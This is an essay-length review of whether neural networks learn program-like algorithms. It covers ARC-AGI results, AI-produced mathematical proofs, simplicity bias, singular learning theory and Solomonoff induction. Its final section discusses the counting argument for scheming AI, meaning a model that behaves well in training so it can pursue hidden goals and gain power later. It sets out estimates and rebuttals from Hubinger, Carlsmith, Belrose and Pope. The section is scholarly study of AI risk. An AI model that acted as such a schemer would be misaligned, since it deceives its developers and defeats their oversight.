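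Test-time training is harder to reconcile with Chollet's claim, because it adapts to new puzzles by gradient descent alone. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small transformer from scratch on the example pairs of all the puzzles, including the test puzzles, and hid only the test answers. Each puzzle has its own list of adjustable numbers, which the network adds to every token. During training, this list has to come to represent the puzzle's rule, while the shared weights learn what different rules have in common. The network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, another 2025 prize-winner, has no earlier training. It trains on a single puzzle by searching for a short description of it, and solves between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1.

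The rules may not be entirely new to such a network, since Vakde notes that every concept in the test puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles. But the test puzzles combine those concepts differently, so gradient descent can produce some of the generalisation that Chollet expected only from program search. The approach has also improved, and by late 2026 a model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, had reached 36% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.

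ARC-AGI-3 gives the clearest evidence that the weights and the whole system need separate descriptions, because the same weights can get very different scores. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the two settings let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its earlier reasoning between moves and compress long histories. The software in Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* makes the model write each game's mechanism as an executable program, check it against everything observed so far, and plan its moves inside the program. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13% on the public games without this software and 95% with it.

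Later models needed less help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game state. It used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. It scored 63% when it could carry over only the notes it chose to keep, and nearly 100% when it could also keep its reasoning between moves.

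With these rule sets, the system updates an explicit state by applying the same rule repeatedly, which Othello-GPT could not do. But the rules are in the text, and nobody has shown that the weights represent the game in the same way. Chollet was largely right that base models handle new puzzles badly in one pass, and adding program search did turn out to be very effective. These scores refute the claim that systems built on deep learning can't solve new problems.

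### Wrong answers that short programs reproduce

A system that follows rules should make mistakes that a slightly wrong rule explains. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, looked for such rules behind thousands of wrong answers that people and two reasoning models gave to ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. For each wrong answer, they started from a correct program for the puzzle and asked a language model to propose changes to a few lines that might explain the error. They kept an altered program only if running it produced exactly the same wrong grid.

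In the puzzle about the least common shape, for example, many people coloured the wrong shape red. A program that picks the rightmost shape reproduces their answer. That rule works on the first two example pairs but not the third, so these people may have settled on a rule before checking all the examples.

The method reproduced 49% of the human errors and slightly more of the models':

| System | Puzzles solved | Errors reproduced | How much shorter the error programs were |
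|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25% | 63% | 29% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 52% | 12% |

The last column compares programs for wrong answers with programs that the same method produced for right answers, because the method itself tends to shorten programs. "Effort" controls how much a model writes before answering. The first three rows share the same weights, but the preference for oversimplified rules weakens when the system takes more steps, so it isn't a fixed property of the network.

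This is good evidence that a program often predicts the behaviour of the whole system, including its mistakes, but much weaker evidence about the mechanism. LeGris and colleagues say that their programs don't describe how a person or model inferred a rule. The wrong grids they could explain typically matched more than one program each, and around half of the errors matched none. A collection of heuristics that usually agreed with a simple rule could have produced the same grids.

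### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released manuscripts by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 open problems and solved or made progress on 372. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of full solutions at 63%. It also reports that most of the results were general proofs and only 21% were counterexamples, which a system might find by trying many cases. For 42% there was a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, so readers don't need to trust the model's reasoning. Gasarch (2026) points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that people still have to confirm that the formal statement is the one they meant.

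One result concerns colouring the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018, Aubrey de Grey showed that this takes at least five colours by finding a set of 1,581 points that can't be coloured with four. OpenAI's model proved that five are not enough either. It showed that if a colouring with five colours existed, so would a better-behaved one, called weakly measurable, and then that no weakly measurable colouring with five colours exists. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had assumed that the model instead found a larger set of points. Mathematicians already knew about measurable colourings, but using a weak version of them to settle the question for all colourings was new.

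The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, released on 26 October, bears more directly on interpolation. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting n yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Under the hypothesis, every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, and OpenAI's came with a machine-checked proof.

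That method is a program in the strict sense, because it works for every n. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's version is faster than trying every combination only when there are more than 10^10000 variables. Nobody could run an example of that size, so no training set contained cases in which such a method was faster. The models had to find an argument, because they had no examples of the method's success to fit a curve through.

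More results followed in November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It means that the circuits of addition and multiplication gates needed to compute a certain function of a table of numbers grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size. *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes both proofs of VP ≠ VNP as combining an elaborate new way of shortening a computation with diagonalisation, one of the oldest techniques in the field. A day later, a proof appeared that the time needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as n^(9/4). In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had expected this growth rate to be nearly as hard to settle as P ≠ NP.

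Many of these proofs at least partly recombine known ideas, which someone could cite to argue that networks only interpolate. But recombination is different from smooth averaging. A blend of two valid proofs is not usually valid, because one wrong step invalidates the argument. If "interpolation" covers any new arrangement of familiar steps, it also covers most human mathematics, and calling a system an interpolator no longer helps predict which problems it will fail on.

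The people involved contributed to varying degrees. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) says that people still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. But the three computer scientists who published a faster way to find the cheapest network connecting a set of points wrote that the main ideas came entirely from GPT-6.2 Astra, and that they had checked and simplified them. The human contribution to most of the October manuscripts is hard to judge because OpenAI released the prompts for only ten.

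The limits on what a transformer can do in one pass depend on unproved conjectures, such as the conjecture that NC1 is larger than TC0. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect that conjecture, but it shows that a hypothesis can be a standard assumption for 27 years and still be false.

All of these proofs are evidence about whole systems. Leech and colleagues estimate that each October result took between one and twenty million tokens, which means about as many forward passes. Suppose each pass had a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a fatal mistake that was never corrected. A chain of a million passes would then succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. Either single passes are far more reliable than that, or the systems detect and correct their mistakes, as the best ARC systems do when they test a program and revise it. If they do correct mistakes, the individual steps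 don't have to be exact, so a model could add 36 and 59 with a loose collection of heuristics in one pass and still produce a correct proof over a million passes.

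## Whether training favours short programs

The modular addition networks first stored their answers and later replaced them with a compact method, although both solutions fitted the training data. One explanation is that training generally favours short programs. In the strongest version of this view, gradient descent is a practical approximation to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff described in the 1960s. If so, we could predict what a network will learn by finding which short programs fit its training data.

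### Where the preference for short programs comes from

Solomonoff's method predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the predictions of every program that could have produced the data so far. A program of length L bits gets a weight of 2^-L, and this weighting is called the Solomonoff prior.

The weights follow from picking programs at random. Suppose someone tosses a coin N times and feeds the bits to a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. A program that needs K bits fixes the first K of them and leaves the other N − K free. So 2^(N−K) of the 2^N possible strings run that program, a share of 2^-K. With N = 100, a 20-bit program has 2^80 strings and a 30-bit program has 2^70, so the shorter one is 1,024 times as likely.

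The parity of 8 bits shows how this leads to generalisation. Suppose the parity loop takes 100 bits, and a program that stores a table takes 276 bits, 256 for the entries and 20 for the instructions that look them up. Each table program has a weight of 2^-276, but there are 2^256 of them, so their total weight is 2^-20, far more than the loop's 2^-100. Each training example then rules out half of the remaining tables. After 80 examples the loop's weight equals the total weight of the remaining tables, and after 100 it is about a million times larger.

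Solomonoff induction also has a guarantee that holds for any data. If a K-bit program computes a rival's predictions, the mixture's total loss exceeds the rival's by at most K bits, because the mixture includes the rival with a weight of 2^-K. But the full method is uncomputable, and even the approximate versions take exponential time. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, and changing the universal machine can change every length by up to a fixed amount. This matters little with unlimited data but can matter a lot with limited data, since a 50-bit change in length changes a program's weight by a factor of about 10^15.

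### Networks with random weights

A similar argument applies to neural networks. The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's weights to the function the network computes. Many settings give the same function. For example, if all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, its incoming weights can take any value without affecting the output. A function that needs only a few units leaves most of the weights free, so it should take up a larger share of weight space than one that needs all the units.

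In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis tested this on a network with seven input bits, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output bit. They drew up to ten billion random settings of the weights and recorded which function each setting computed. Some functions came up many times, and the common ones were simple. If all 2^128 possible functions (about 3 × 10^38) were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would be less than one in 10^18. They measured simplicity by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is based on the number of new patterns that appear as one reads through a function's 128 outputs written as a string.

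Mingard, Rees and colleagues, a group that includes Valle-Pérez and Louis, describe the pattern with an upper bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here P(f) is the probability that random weights compute the function f, K(f) is an estimate of its complexity, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. They report that other measures of complexity correlate well with Lempel-Ziv on this task, so the result probably doesn't depend on the choice of measure. One can also prove a form of the bias for a perceptron, a network with no hidden layers. With random weights and no constant term, every possible number of 1s among its answers is equally likely. For 7-bit strings there are 128 possible numbers, so the function that always answers 0 has a probability of 1/128. If each answer were chosen by a coin toss, that function would have a probability of 1/2^128.

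However, the bound is only an upper limit, so a simple function can still be rare. Mingard and colleagues also report that random networks tend to compute functions whose output seldom changes when one input bit flips. Parity has a very short program, but its output changes with every flip, which is the opposite of what random networks usually compute. "Simple" here therefore partly means smooth, and one would expect an interpolator to prefer smooth functions too.

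### Does gradient descent inherit the bias?

Mingard and colleagues describe a study that compared training with random draws of weights. It estimated how often gradient descent arrives at each function that fits the training data, and how often random weights compute that function when only weights that fit the data are kept. The two probabilities were close for several kinds of network on images of digits and clothes and on film reviews. Mingard and colleagues conclude that gradient descent isn't the main reason networks generalise. They treat the choice of training settings, such as the number of examples per step, as a smaller effect of perhaps five percentage points.

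That study calculated the random-weight probabilities using Gaussian processes, the smooth fitting method that describes infinitely wide networks. It is therefore good evidence that the preference doesn't depend on gradient descent, but weak evidence that the preference is for programs.

*Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) avoided the approximation by guessing weights at random. Its simplest method drew weights until a network got every training example right, then tested that network on new examples. With few training examples, the only case where guessing is practical, the guessed networks were about as accurate as those trained by gradient descent. In 2024, Peleg and Hein made the same kind of comparison with networks of different sizes. Wider networks generalised better, but only when trained by gradient descent, so the benefit came from the training method.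 Deeper networks generalised worse with either method, so that effect came from the architecture.

Wenzel and colleagues reported in 2020 that, for larger networks, careful sampling from the Bayesian posterior (the distribution of random weights, updated on the training data) gave systematically worse predictions than ordinary gradient descent. So the parameter-function map partly explains why networks generalise, but gradient descent also contributes, by an amount that depends on the network.

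### Furman's program-synthesis hypothesis

Furman proposed in 2026 that deep learning succeeds because it searches for simple, compositional programs that explain the data. He cites the algorithms and circuits that researchers have found inside networks, as well as indirect evidence from three puzzles.

One puzzle is how a network of practical size can represent its task at all. To approximate every smooth function of d inputs with an error of ε, any standard method needs at least about ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures how smooth the functions are. With ε = 0.1 and r = 2, ten inputs need about 10^5 parameters and 100 inputs need about 10^50. Networks that process images have thousands of inputs, so the functions they learn must have some special structure. Furman thinks these functions are built step by step from simple parts.

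Depth helps with functions of that kind. A layer of two units can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so that both ends land on 0 and the middle lands on 1. Twenty such layers, with 40 units in all, produce a zigzag with about a million straight pieces. A network with a single hidden layer gains at most one piece per unit, so it needs about a million units to produce the same zigzag.

The other two puzzles concern what networks learn. The same image classifier generalises when trained on real labels but memorises random ones. Furman's explanation is that only the real labels can be produced by a short program. Networks with different designs also often learn internal representations that a simple linear map can translate into one another. He takes this as a sign that different searches are finding similar programs.

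All of this fits the hypothesis, but most of it also fits other views. Gaussian processes treat real and random labels differently too. Similar representations could come from shared patterns in the data, whatever method the networks use. The zigzag is a fixed composition of layers, so it supports circuits rather than programs that work at any length.

The argument about dimension is stronger, but it also has a rival explanation, which is that the data vary in few dimensions. Mingard and colleagues cite an estimate that images of handwritten digits have only about 15 effective dimensions, although they have 784 pixels. By the same formula, 15 dimensions need about 30 million numbers, which is practical even without compositional structure. But the estimate for the CIFAR10 photographs is about 35 dimensions, which would still need more than 10^17 numbers. Low dimension alone therefore can't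 explain how networks classify photographs, and some further structure, such as composition, probably contributes.

One reader with a doctorate in program synthesis objected that the hypothesis amounts to calling programs fancy curves. Furman replied that he was claiming the reverse, that what looks like ordinary curve fitting is in fact a search among programs, which isn't true of fitting a polynomial. The reader then asked who would disagree, since a network surely reuses intermediate results. But the reader expected networks to resemble biological systems, modular in many ways but with many odd dependencies, and to find fairly simple solutions rather than the simplest. That is a much weaker claim than Solomonoff induction, and it is closer to what researchers have found inside language models and Othello-GPT.

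### Two problems the hypothesis has to solve

Furman concedes that the hypothesis isn't yet precise, for two reasons. The first is that nobody has defined a program in a continuous space of weights. The function a network computes isn't enough to identify its program, because a lookup table and the trigonometric method give identical answers for every pair of numbers modulo 113. Dividing weight space into a region for each program doesn't work either. Suppose a single weight controls how strongly a subroutine affects the output. As the weight rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the network changes from a program without the subroutine to one with it, but no value marks the switch.

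Another reader suggested dropping the programs and saying only that networks prefer simple functions. Furman answered that gradient descent changes a particular implementation of a function, not the function in the abstract, and that two networks that compute the same function can respond differently to the same training step. He therefore places an "effective program" between the weights and the function. This is reasonable, because the clock and pizza networks for modular addition gave the same answers by different methods, but it makes defining the effective program more urgent.

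The second problem is how a local search could find short programs. Solomonoff's method compares all programs at once, whereas gradient descent only takes small steps downhill. Furman looks for an answer in the parameter-function map. If a network's outputs could move in a straight line towards the correct ones, the squared error would fall the whole way, but the map determines which routes are available. He conjectures that simple programs lie on the way to complicated ones that share parts with them, so that training can build a solution in stages.

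A short program doesn't help gradient descent if partial progress toward it doesn't improve accuracy. Suppose the answer is the parity of a hidden subset of 50 bits out of 100. The program is short because it needs only the parity loop and 100 bits to name the subset. Solomonoff induction would find it after a few hundred examples, and so would a student who can solve linear equations. But the parities of any two different subsets agree on exactly half of all strings, so a guess that includes 49 of the 50 relevant bits is no more accurate than one that includes none. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no signal to follow.

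Some critics of the comparison with Solomonoff induction use this as their main example. They argue that a network has to reach each solution by modifying an earlier one, so a "learning story" must lead from random weights to the final algorithm. Furman partly agrees. Asked whether a network's inductive bias is simply that of a machine fed random weights, he guessed that this might be about 80% of the explanation. He gave pseudorandom functions as an exception, because some weights compute them but gradient descent will practically never find those weights.

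### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, has a measure of simplicity that applies directly to weights. It measures how much of weight space fits the data nearly as well as the best setting, rather than how many weights there are. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ as ε gets smaller. The exponent λ is called the learning coefficient, and a low λ means that many nearby settings work almost as well as the best one.

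It is easy to calculate for small examples:

| Excess loss near the best setting | Acceptable settings | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w² | w within √ε of 0 | 1/2 |
| w₁² + w₂² | A disc of radius √ε | 1 |
| w₁², with w₂ having no effect | A strip of half-width √ε | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | w within ε^(1/4) of 0 | 1/4 |

An ordinary weight adds 1/2 to λ, one that matters only slightly adds less, and one with no effect adds nothing, so λ is like half the number of weights that matter.

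With n training examples, an excess loss much smaller than 1/n is too small to detect. The settings that the data can't tell apart therefore have a volume of about n^-λ. This leads to Watanabe's formula for the free energy, which measures how badly a region of weight space does in the eyes of a Bayesian learner:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

L is the average loss at the best setting in the region, and the probability the learner assigns to a region is proportional to e^-F. Suppose two regions fit equally well, one with λ = 10 and the other with λ = 15. With n = 10^6 examples, the first is about n^(15−10), or 10^30, times as probable as the second, if we ignore smaller terms in the formula.

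Fit matters more as the data grow, because nL grows faster than λ log n. Suppose the second region's loss is lower by 0.0001 per example. With 100,000 examples, the lower loss reduces the second region's free energy by 10 relative to the first, but its higher λ adds about 58, so a Bayesian learner favours the simpler first region. With a million examples the figures are 100 and 69, and the learner favours the more complicated second region. The learner can therefore switch abruptly to a more complicated solution as more data come in.

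The formula describes a learner that weighs all settings at once, but a network that starts near the second region may stay there, despite odds of 10^30 against it, if no downhill path leads out. Furman acknowledges that the theory is classically Bayesian and hopes, among other things, that it can be extended to gradient descent.

### Turing machines with a noisy instruction table

The learning coefficient λ measures volume, which has no obvious connection to programs. Murfet and Troiani (2026), in *Programs as Singularities*, connect the two for Turing machines. They let each entry in a machine's instruction table be uncertain, so the universal machine running it sometimes misreads an instruction. An ordinary Turing machine is the special case without misreadings. The noisy machines around it form a continuous space with a loss, so one can define λ for a program in the same way as for a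 network.

They work through a small machine that accepts a string of As and Bs if it contains an A. Around this machine, the space has 30 directions, each of which makes one kind of misreading more likely. They ran the machine for two steps on the six strings of one or two letters. In 24 of the directions, a single misreading never changed the answer. For example, once the machine has read an A, it accepts and stays in that state, so the symbol it writes doesn't matter. Two combinations of the other six directions cancelled out, at least for small changes. That left four directions in which the loss curves upwards. In one of them, the machine misreads the instruction to keep accepting and rejects strings it should accept.

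In the 24 harmless directions, a wrong answer requires at least two misreadings. The probability of a wrong answer therefore grows with the square of the error rate, and the loss grows with the fourth power, as in the last row of the table above. Murfet and Troiani use this scaling to show that λ for these directions alone is at most 6, whereas 24 ordinary weights would give 12.

Two Turing machines that compute the same function can therefore have different learning coefficients, and a Bayesian learner will prefer one to the other. This supports Furman's view that the mechanism matters as well as the function. But the learner doesn't simply prefer short programs, since error correction makes a program more robust and can lower λ, even though it may take extra instructions.

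The construction also depends on many choices. Murfet and Troiani point out that a universal machine with a built-in shortcut could skip part of a program, so the structure of that part would have no effect on λ. They also say that most ways of making Turing machines continuous would reveal nothing about a program's structure beyond roughly its length. They fix the number of steps and use a finite set of inputs, so their analysis doesn't extend to inputs of arbitrary length, which a program in the strict sense can handle. They suggest that the weights of neural networks may reveal internal structure in the same way, but they prove their results for Turing machines.

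### A bound that runs in one direction

A second paper, *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026), connects λ to the Solomonoff prior itself. For any Bayesian model that a computer can evaluate and that meets some technical conditions, the paper constructs a single program that imitates the model. The program uses random bits to choose a small cell of weight space, generates an observation from the weights at its centre, then narrows the cell and repeats. At step t the cell is small enough that the log-probability of the next observation is off by at most 1/t². These errors add up to at most π²/6, however long the data, so the probability the program gives any dataset is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian model's.

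Solomonoff's mixture contains every program, including this one, so it can't do much worse. If M is the probability that the mixture gives to n observations, then

−log M ≤ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

The first two terms are the ones in Watanabe's formula, and m is a whole number that makes a small correction. The constant covers the length of the program and doesn't grow with the data. The second term is roughly the number of bits needed to write down the weights as precisely as the data justify, so in this sense λ measures a description length. With λ = 10 and a million examples, the term is about 200 bits.

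The inequality shows that Solomonoff's mixture predicts about as well as any Bayesian model of this kind, up to a constant. It puts no limit on how much worse the model may be, so it doesn't prove that neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction. The same argument applies to a model that gives every bit a probability of one half. On the sequence 010101…, that model incurs a loss of one bit at every step forever, while the mixture soon learns the pattern.

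No computable predictor can match the mixture on all data. For any network and training procedure, there is a sequence in which the next bit is always the one to which the network assigns the lower probability. The network loses at least one bit at every step of this sequence. But a program can generate the sequence by training and running the network and reversing its predictions, so the mixture's total loss never exceeds the length of that program. Networks could therefore approximate Solomonoff induction only on a limited range of data, and anyone who claims they do has to specify that range and show that training works there.

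### A guarantee for data from short programs

In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026) define a small programming language with loops, conditions and basic arithmetic, and show how to turn any program in it into a neural network for inputs up to a chosen size. A short program gives a network with a short description, because the network's weights are repetitive and can be compressed. They prove that, of the networks that fit all the training examples, the one with the shortest description will probably do well on new examples.

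The proof works because there are few short descriptions. At most 2^1000 networks have a description of exactly 1,000 bits. A network that is wrong on more than 1% of inputs has less than a 0.99^70,000 chance of getting 70,000 random training examples right. Multiplying the two numbers gives a chance below about 3 in 100,000 that any network with a 1,000-bit description is this inaccurate and still gets every example right.

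Their main example is recognising prime numbers. If the training examples are n random numbers up to N, the shortest network's error is at most proportional to (ln N)/n. Only about one number in ln N is prime, so a network that always answered "not prime" would have an error of only about 1/ln N. When n is much larger than (ln N)², the shortest network's error must be well below that, so it must get most of the primes right. For numbers up to a billion, (ln N)² is about 430, although the theorem also involves a constant that depends on the program.

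This shows that a preference for short descriptions would be enough for generalisation when a short program generated the data. It doesn't show that gradient descent has this preference, because the theorem assumes that someone has already found the shortest network. The hidden parity task shows how large the gap can be between a short network existing and gradient descent finding it. Chatterjee and Sudijono also construct a separate network for each N and say that their results don't cover longer inputs, so these networks are closer to Boolean circuits than to programs.

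### Language models as lossy compressors

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) rejects some researchers' claim that language models approximate Solomonoff induction just by learning to predict the next token. Training rewards a model for matching the probabilities of the next token in its data, not for weighting explanations by program length. The paper also notes that one published argument for the claim assumes that the model's prior is already close to Solomonoff's, which is the point in dispute.

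They also report testing 26 versions of language models, with between 0.8 and 35 billion weights. Each model had to predict the next digit in sequences generated by a collection of 177,591 programs. They compared the models with a simple rule that predicts each symbol from how often it has appeared so far. A mixture of predictors that gives this rule a tenth of its weight can never do more than log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits worse than the rule, because it gives any sequence at least a tenth of the probability that the rule does.

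No model stayed within that limit. After 24 symbols, the best was 4.5 bits behind the simple rule, the median was 36.5 bits behind and the worst was 128 bits behind. Over 256 symbols, the three best models levelled off at 7 to 13 bits behind, while others kept falling further back.

The limit of 3.32 bits is somewhat arbitrary, because a Solomonoff mixture could easily give the counting rule less than a tenth of its weight. A deficit that levels off at 7 to 13 bits would fit a weight between 1/128 and 1/8,192. A deficit that keeps growing is much stronger evidence against such a mixture, since no mixture that includes the rule can behave that way. But some of the loss came from the models assigning probability to continuations the programs never produce, including text outside the set of allowed symbols. A model might do this because it doesn't recognise the format, even if it is good at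 finding patterns.

The test is therefore good evidence that these models don't behave like Solomonoff's mixture on unfamiliar sequences, but it doesn't rule out that they have learned some programs. Zenil and colleagues accept that a network may learn program-like procedures. They also consider newer systems such as Fable and Astra better candidates for this kind of induction, because they think these systems build and test explicit models as well as predicting text.

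### Simplicity depends on the architecture

In response to Furman, one reader pointed out that architecture and data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training examples) clearly affect how well networks generalise. If every large network had the same built-in preference for short programs, its design should make little difference. A possible reply is that architectures are like different universal machines, for which program lengths differ by at most a constant. But with limited data that constant can determine what a network learns, so predicting the result would require knowing the architecture.

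The bias towards simple functions can even disappear. Mingard and colleagues describe deep networks whose units use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. If the random starting weights vary too widely, these networks become chaotic, meaning that tiny differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. The bias then weakens, and Mingard and colleagues prove that with unlimited depth every function becomes equally likely. A learner that starts with every function equally likely learns nothing from examples about inputs it hasn't seen. After it has seen the answers for 100 of the 128 strings of 7 bits, half of the functions that fit those answers still output 1 for any remaining string, and half output 0. Engineers don't normally use such settings, but the result shows that not all networks have this bias.

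Ordinary network designs also differ in which tasks are simple for them. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the task just as simple for a fully connected network, which can learn it as well as before because its design treats all pixels alike. The task becomes much more complicated for a convolutional network, which applies the same small detectors all over the image and loses most of its advantage when the pixels are scrambled.

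A single pass through a network has a fixed number of steps, so it may also be more natural to compare networks to circuits than to programs. A method that is short to write down could require a circuit far too large for the network to represent.

A recurrent network that van Rossem and Saxe trained on parity generalised to much longer strings, but none of Huang and colleagues' transformers did. The shortest program for parity is the same for both designs, so its length can't explain why only the recurrent network learned it.

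## The counting argument for scheming AI

A schemer does well in training in order to gain power later. It can give the same answers as an honest model (one that does well because it has the goal its developers intended) until it has a chance to act on its real aims. The training data then can't determine which of the two gradient descent will produce, so the outcome depends on gradient descent's inductive bias. The counting argument is an attempt to predict the outcome from how many models of each kind there are. The count depends on whether "models" means functions, programs or settings of a network's weights.

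### The argument and Carlsmith's reservations

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) used an analogy. Suppose God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible says. Blaise Pascal follows it because he expects punishment if he doesn't. A model like Christ has the intended goal built in, a model like Luther has a pointer to it (an instruction to find out what the developers want and do that), and a model like Pascal is a schemer. There is essentially one Christ and a few Luthers, but a Pascal can care about anything, as long as he cares about the long term. Hubinger concluded that training would probably produce a Pascal.

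He also put the argument in terms of simplicity. Suppose a model consists of a world model, a planning procedure and an objective. Every capable model needs much the same world model and planner, so the difference in description length comes from the objective. The intended goal takes longer to describe as the task gets more complicated, but a schemer can always use the simplest long-term goal available, such as making paperclips.

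*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out the argument more cautiously. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training scores its behaviour. A non-schemer has to want something closely tied to those coins or to the reward itself, while a schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness for the rest of time. In that sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training, so, other things being equal, we should expect a schemer.

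Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it, because the argument treats every model as equally likely. Suppose Bob's area has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob prefers Mexican food, the number of each kind is a poor guide to where he will eat.

He also points out that selection can quickly overcome a large imbalance in the number of possible goals. If there were 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent halved the possibilities, 100 steps would make up the difference. A large training run may have more than a million. But those steps would have to favour non-schemers, and by assumption both kinds of model get the same reward. Even a small advantage for non-schemers could be enough, but the example gives no reason to think they have one.

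Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument: there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason not to. He admits that this argument is informal and unprincipled. He puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that understands its own situation and is trained with standard methods. That estimate also reflects arguments about how training proceeds.

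### The same reasoning predicts overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) replied with a parallel argument. A network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, whereas one that overfits can do anything on inputs it hasn't seen. There are therefore more possible networks that overfit than generalise, so by the same reasoning, training should produce one that overfits.

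Their example is adding two numbers between 0 and 9,999. There are 100 million such sums and 19,999 possible answers, which gives about 10^430,100,828 ways to fill in the table of answers. Fixing the answers to 992 training examples still leaves about 10^430,096,561 ways. A table picked at random from these would get only about 5,000 of the other sums right, yet networks trained on those 992 examples do generalise.

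Networks can represent at least some of the bad tables. Goldstein and colleagues rewarded networks for failing on a separate set of examples, and found some that fit their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new examples. Many of these were close in weight space to the networks that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary training reached 98.5% on a test where the nearby bad networks all scored below 53%.

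Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome unless there is a reason to favour some. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates the problem with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if you pick the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The question has no single answer until someone specifies how to draw the chord, and a "random model" is just as poorly defined. The post still accepts counting arguments as some evidence, but gives them less weight the further they are from how training really works.

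Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their parallel argument is a good reason not to count functions, but it doesn't support a number that low. The networks in their examples generalised to new inputs of the same kind as the training data. A competent schemer would get those inputs right too, and would behave differently only where misbehaving would benefit it.

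One reader of the essay offered more relevant evidence. A model trained on a video game learned to run to the right instead of fetching a coin, because the coin was always at the right end of the level. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels fixed this, although a huge number of other rules would also have fitted those levels. Another reader replied that this model could not have schemed, since playing along with training was far beyond its abilities. The result suggests that networks often learn the natural goal from a few informative examples, but it doesn't show what happens once a model can fake that goal.

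### Functions, algorithms and weights

Hubinger replied in the comments that Belrose and Pope had counted functions when they should have counted algorithms. A function is only a list of answers, and many algorithms can compute the same one. He asked readers to find the mistake in the following argument. If some data points lie on a straight line, there is only one way to implement the line. A program that memorises the points can do anything elsewhere, so there are many ways to memorise, and a learner will therefore memorise.

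The mistake is claiming that there is only one way to implement the line. Adding comments or other unused bits to the shortest program for the line gives another program that implements it. Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long, the line needs 100 bits and storing the points needs 500. Then 900 bits are free when implementing the line, so at least 2^900 programs do it, while about 2^500 programs memorise the points, whatever answers they give elsewhere. Programs for the line therefore outnumber memorising programs by a factor of at least 2^400. If we count algorithms this way, the argument for overfitting fails, but the argument for scheming doesn't necessarily fail too.

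Belrose answered that the published argument is most naturally read as counting functions. Another critic, Alex Turner, pointed out that Hubinger had counted only one Christ in his talk, although infinitely many settings of the weights could compute the same function. Hubinger said he had simplified the argument for the talk and had always meant to count algorithms.

Their more important disagreement was over whether reasoning about Turing machines applies to neural networks. Belrose objected that gradient descent adjusts the weights of an arithmetic circuit whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. In a separate discussion, Belrose wrote that networks' simplicity bias was unlikely to have anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program for a task. Hubinger replied that he used program length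 because it is easy to reason about, that it wasn't his reason for expecting deception, and that the method could easily be adapted to algorithms of a fixed size.

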